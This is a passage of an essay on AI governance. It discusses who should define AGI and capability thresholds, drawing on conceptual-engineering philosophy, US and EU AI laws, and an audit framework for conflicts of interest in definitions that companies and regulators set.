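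Matthieu Queloz and Friedemann Bieber think that in a liberal democracy, the public's reluctance to adopt new or revised concepts is partly a protection, though conceptual engineers usually regard it as an obstacle. An institution that could change how everyone thinks might fall into the wrong hands, and citizens can't genuinely consent to a policy if someone else has settled the concepts they use to judge it. Queloz and Bieber make an exception for professions that need to coordinate their terms. METR can reasonably insist that all its staff measure a "time horizon" in the same way, but it would be far more dangerous for a government to tell newspapers what they could call AGI, even if its definition was excellent.

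### Concepts that stay contested

W. B. Gallie's account of essentially contested concepts gives another reason not to appoint one authority over the concept of AGI. Gallie listed several features that terms such as "art" and "democracy" share. People use such a term to credit something with a valuable achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can rank differently, and new circumstances can change what counts. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the term. Gallie also required that rival users all look back to an example whose authority they accept, and that their competition could help maintain or improve the original achievement.

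AGI has most of these features. The example everyone accepts would presumably be a human being, since even people who disagree about Astra mostly agree that a healthy adult has the intelligence in question. But they rank the parts of that intelligence differently. Hendrycks and colleagues insist on long-term memory, while Chollet cares most about learning quickly. Aguilera Briones doesn't decide whether AGI meets the condition about a shared example, and LeCun, who denies that human intelligence is general, might say that it doesn't.

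If Gallie's account fits, the argument over AGI is partly about which human abilities matter, and it would be a loss if a committee ended it. But people sometimes need a decision anyway. In 1928 an American customs court had to rule on whether *Bird in Space*, a smooth bronze by Constantin Brancusi, was a work of art, because customs officers had charged the 40% duty on ordinary metal goods. The court ruled that it was, which settled the duty but left critics free to judge the sculpture for themselves.

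### Narrow concepts are easier to change

Van de Poel's distinction between generic and specific concepts explains why the customs court could succeed. People use a *generic* concept, such as control, freedom or death, in many settings or for many purposes. A *specific* concept has a clear purpose in a particular setting. Engineers, for example, speak of "closed-loop control" when a system adjusts itself in response to its own results, as a thermostat does. The difference is one of degree, and a specific concept can become generic as more people take it up.

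He gives four reasons why generic concepts resist deliberate redesign. They have no single purpose by which to judge a new version, and changing one disturbs other concepts that depend on it. Too many people use them for anyone to control how they are used. It is also unclear who would have the authority to change them, whereas people who use a specific concept in their work have at least some claim to define it.

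Van de Poel's best example is brain death. The mechanical ventilator let doctors keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working. In 1957 anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII whether such a patient was dead, and he referred the question back to the medical profession. A Harvard committee later introduced the concept of brain death in a report, to help doctors decide how to treat these patients and when they could take organs for transplant. Van de Poel thinks the committee succeeded because it did not offer a general theory of life and death, and that people were much less happy with the report when they read it as redefining death for everyone.

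Even this narrow concept was not up to doctors alone. New Jersey law bars them from declaring a patient dead based on loss of brain function if that would violate the patient's religious beliefs. Specialists can establish whether a brain has irreversibly stopped working, but families and legislators have a say in what should follow.

The researchers who first adopted the term AGI used it for a fairly specific concept that distinguished their work from narrow AI. The term has since spread to forecasts, contracts, headlines and sales talks, so the concept is now generic, while capability thresholds are specific. Van de Poel's argument therefore supports leaving the meaning of AGI to public debate and making particular people responsible for narrower concepts such as these thresholds. That responsibility should have limits. Biologists can estimate how much a model would help novices make a weapon,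 but they have no special authority to decide whether everyone else should accept the extra risk.

### Companies, experts, legislators and the public

*Companies* know their models best and can test them before anyone else. They don't need permission to define the terms in their own safety rules, and a firm that had to wait for a committee before restricting a dangerous model would often act too late. Their claim to set a definition is much weaker when it affects other people or makes the company money. Even when a company is right about its own model, outsiders can't easily verify it.

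*Scientific and standards bodies* are more independent and usually have procedures for revising their decisions. Astronomers accepted the IAU's authority to define "planet", though some complained. AI research has no comparable body, and many of the people best qualified to serve on one work for the companies whose models it would judge.

Technical expertise also can't settle every question about how to define AGI. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that people often mistake political questions about AGI for technical ones. Morris and colleagues wanted a common language for measuring progress, but their decision to leave out physical tasks reflects a view about what matters. It may be a good decision, but a computer scientist has no more right than a nurse or a builder to decide whether physical skill belongs in a definition of human-level ability.

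*Legislatures* can bind companies, and voters can remove legislators. A legislature can define a term for a particular law, as the tariff law did with "art", without telling anyone how to use it elsewhere. But legislatures are slow and depend on experts who may have a stake in the definition.

*The public* has the best claim to the ordinary word, because common use gives the word its meaning. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart want far more people to take part in deciding which kinds of machine intelligence are worth building. Members of the public can't be expected to judge whether a model has broken into a browser, but they could say how much risk they would accept for which benefits. A randomly chosen group of citizens, with time to question experts from several sides, might answer that question better than an opinion poll would.

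### The terms in law

Legislators have mostly avoided the word AGI. Laws in Europe, California and New York rely on other terms, and all three use the amount of computation that goes into training a model, measured in arithmetic operations such as additions and multiplications.

| Law or bill | Main term | Training computation | Harm or ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption | Abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models |
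| California's SB 53 (2025) | Frontier model; catastrophic risk | More than 10²⁶ | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Frontier model; critical harm | More than 10²⁶, at a cost above $100 million | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill (2025) | Advanced AI system; artificial superintelligence | More than 10²⁶ | Matching or exceeding people across most domains, with autonomy and the potential to improve itself and escape control |

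Computation is a good trigger in that a company can calculate it before training ends, and the result leaves little room for argument. It is a rougher guide to danger, because better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computation. The European law allows for this by letting a developer argue that a model above 10²⁵ operations poses no systemic risk, and by letting the European Commission designate a model below that threshold as posing one.

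A catastrophe starts at 50 victims under California's law and at 100 under New York's. These numbers are choices about where legal duties should begin, not empirical findings. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York act in December 2025, she negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's. Voters can question and replace the people who set both numbers, but not the people who set the $100 billion figure in the AGI clause.

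The EU AI Act brings generality into law through the term "general-purpose AI model", which it defines partly by "significant generality" and the ability to do a wide range of different tasks competently. This is close to some definitions of AGI, but it causes less trouble because the term only decides which models the rules cover, while the strictest duties depend on systemic risk.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Senate bill shows how much a label can mislead. Most people use "AGI" to mean a system that matches people across most mental work. Under the bill, such a system counts as superintelligence if it is also autonomous and might escape control by changing itself. A senator who heard that "superintelligence" had arrived would probably imagine something far more capable. Congress has used the term AGI in the defence authorization act for 2026, which set up a Pentagon committee to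 study advanced AI. A vague term does little harm there, because the committee can consider several meanings.

A legal definition also needs someone to apply it in time. With Astra, the developer, OpenAI, made the first decision in both the US and the EU. When the model was released, Brockman said that the US government had reviewed it and asked for no changes. Constantin points out that this review was voluntary and expressly not an approval, and that the European Commission can use its own powers to evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

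### An audit of definitions

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones proposed a framework for checking whether a definition of AGI is fit for public use. One part rates the definition on five criteria, including whether anyone could test it and whether its meaning stays stable. The other part is an audit that records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system meets the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise the definition. The framework gives no overall score, because high technical ratings could then mask a serious conflict of interest.

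We can put the same questions to company thresholds and laws:

| | AGI clause, 2019 | AGI clause, October 2025 | Anthropic's research threshold | EU systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft | Anthropic | European Parliament and Council |
| Who gains? | OpenAI from a yes, Microsoft from a no | The same | Anthropic avoids duties with a no | Developers avoid duties with a no |
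| Who certifies? | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares, the panel verifies | Anthropic | The developer notifies, the Commission decides |
| Is there an outside check? | None disclosed | The panel | Reviewers who see what Anthropic shows them | A scientific panel and the courts |
| Who may revise it? | The two companies | The two companies | Anthropic, with a public changelog | The Commission can change the number unless Parliament or the Council objects |

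The audit doesn't show that anyone acted in bad faith, and Aguilera Briones insists that having an interest in a definition doesn't make the definition wrong. But knowing about the interest helps a reader see where to look for problems, which are the board's power to decide alone in the 2019 clause and the choice of experts for the panel in the 2025 version.

The framework has had little testing. Its one author, Aguilera Briones, chose the definitions, did all the scoring and judged how well the framework worked, so nobody knows whether other people would reach the same results. Aguilera Briones admits this and discloses that wider adoption would benefit the author's research program. The audit questions are less vulnerable to this problem than the scores, since most have factual answers that a reader can look up.

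Aguilera Briones is most concerned about countries that have to accept definitions written elsewhere. The 19 countries in one Latin American index produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI. They are unlikely to write the tests that others use. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their clause, but a government that copies a foreign definition into its own rules has no part in such negotiations. It could still employ people who understand the definition well enough to dispute it and to refuse later changes, which would cost far less than building its own leading models.

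### The same question about thresholds

Replacing AGI with capability thresholds leaves the same problem, because the companies that write the thresholds also decide whether they have been met. OpenAI defined "Critical" and decided that Astra met the definition. Anthropic wrote its threshold for automated research, revised it four times and then decided that it had crossed the threshold.

California has partly written this arrangement into law. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they define and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic abilities, and it can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. This is an improvement because it turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But each company still chooses its own thresholds, and can change them as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

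Companies are usually tempted not to declare a dangerous capability, because doing so costs them money. The AGI clause gave OpenAI the opposite incentive, since declaring AGI would have ended its payments to Microsoft. We should therefore be suspicious when a company gains money by declaring that it has reached a threshold, or avoids duties by denying it. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra is more credible because it was costly to the company.

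The AGI clause had an advantage over these thresholds because Microsoft, whose interests were opposed to OpenAI's, took part in the negotiations and had good lawyers. Within seven years, OpenAI had lost its power to decide alone. Nobody with comparable power negotiates for the people a pathogen might infect. Regulators could do so, as could independent assessors with a right to see the evidence, which METR doesn't have.

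Definitions written after the fact are another problem. The Decoder reports that Altman and Pachocki aim to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and plan to "define what that means" at that point. This is fairly harmless for a research goal, but if a safety threshold were defined this way, a company could look at its model before deciding where to set the threshold.

One remedy is to divide the work. A company could propose a threshold and the tests for it, outside specialists could check whether the tests measure the right ability, and an elected legislature, or a regulator that answers to one, could decide how much risk is acceptable. Later changes would apply only to models the company had not yet begun to assess, though the company could always choose to be stricter. This would slow honest corrections, since few regulators could match the speed with which Anthropic has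 corrected its own wording. A reasonable compromise would let a company make such corrections at once but require an outsider's agreement before a correction could exempt a model that the old wording would have covered.
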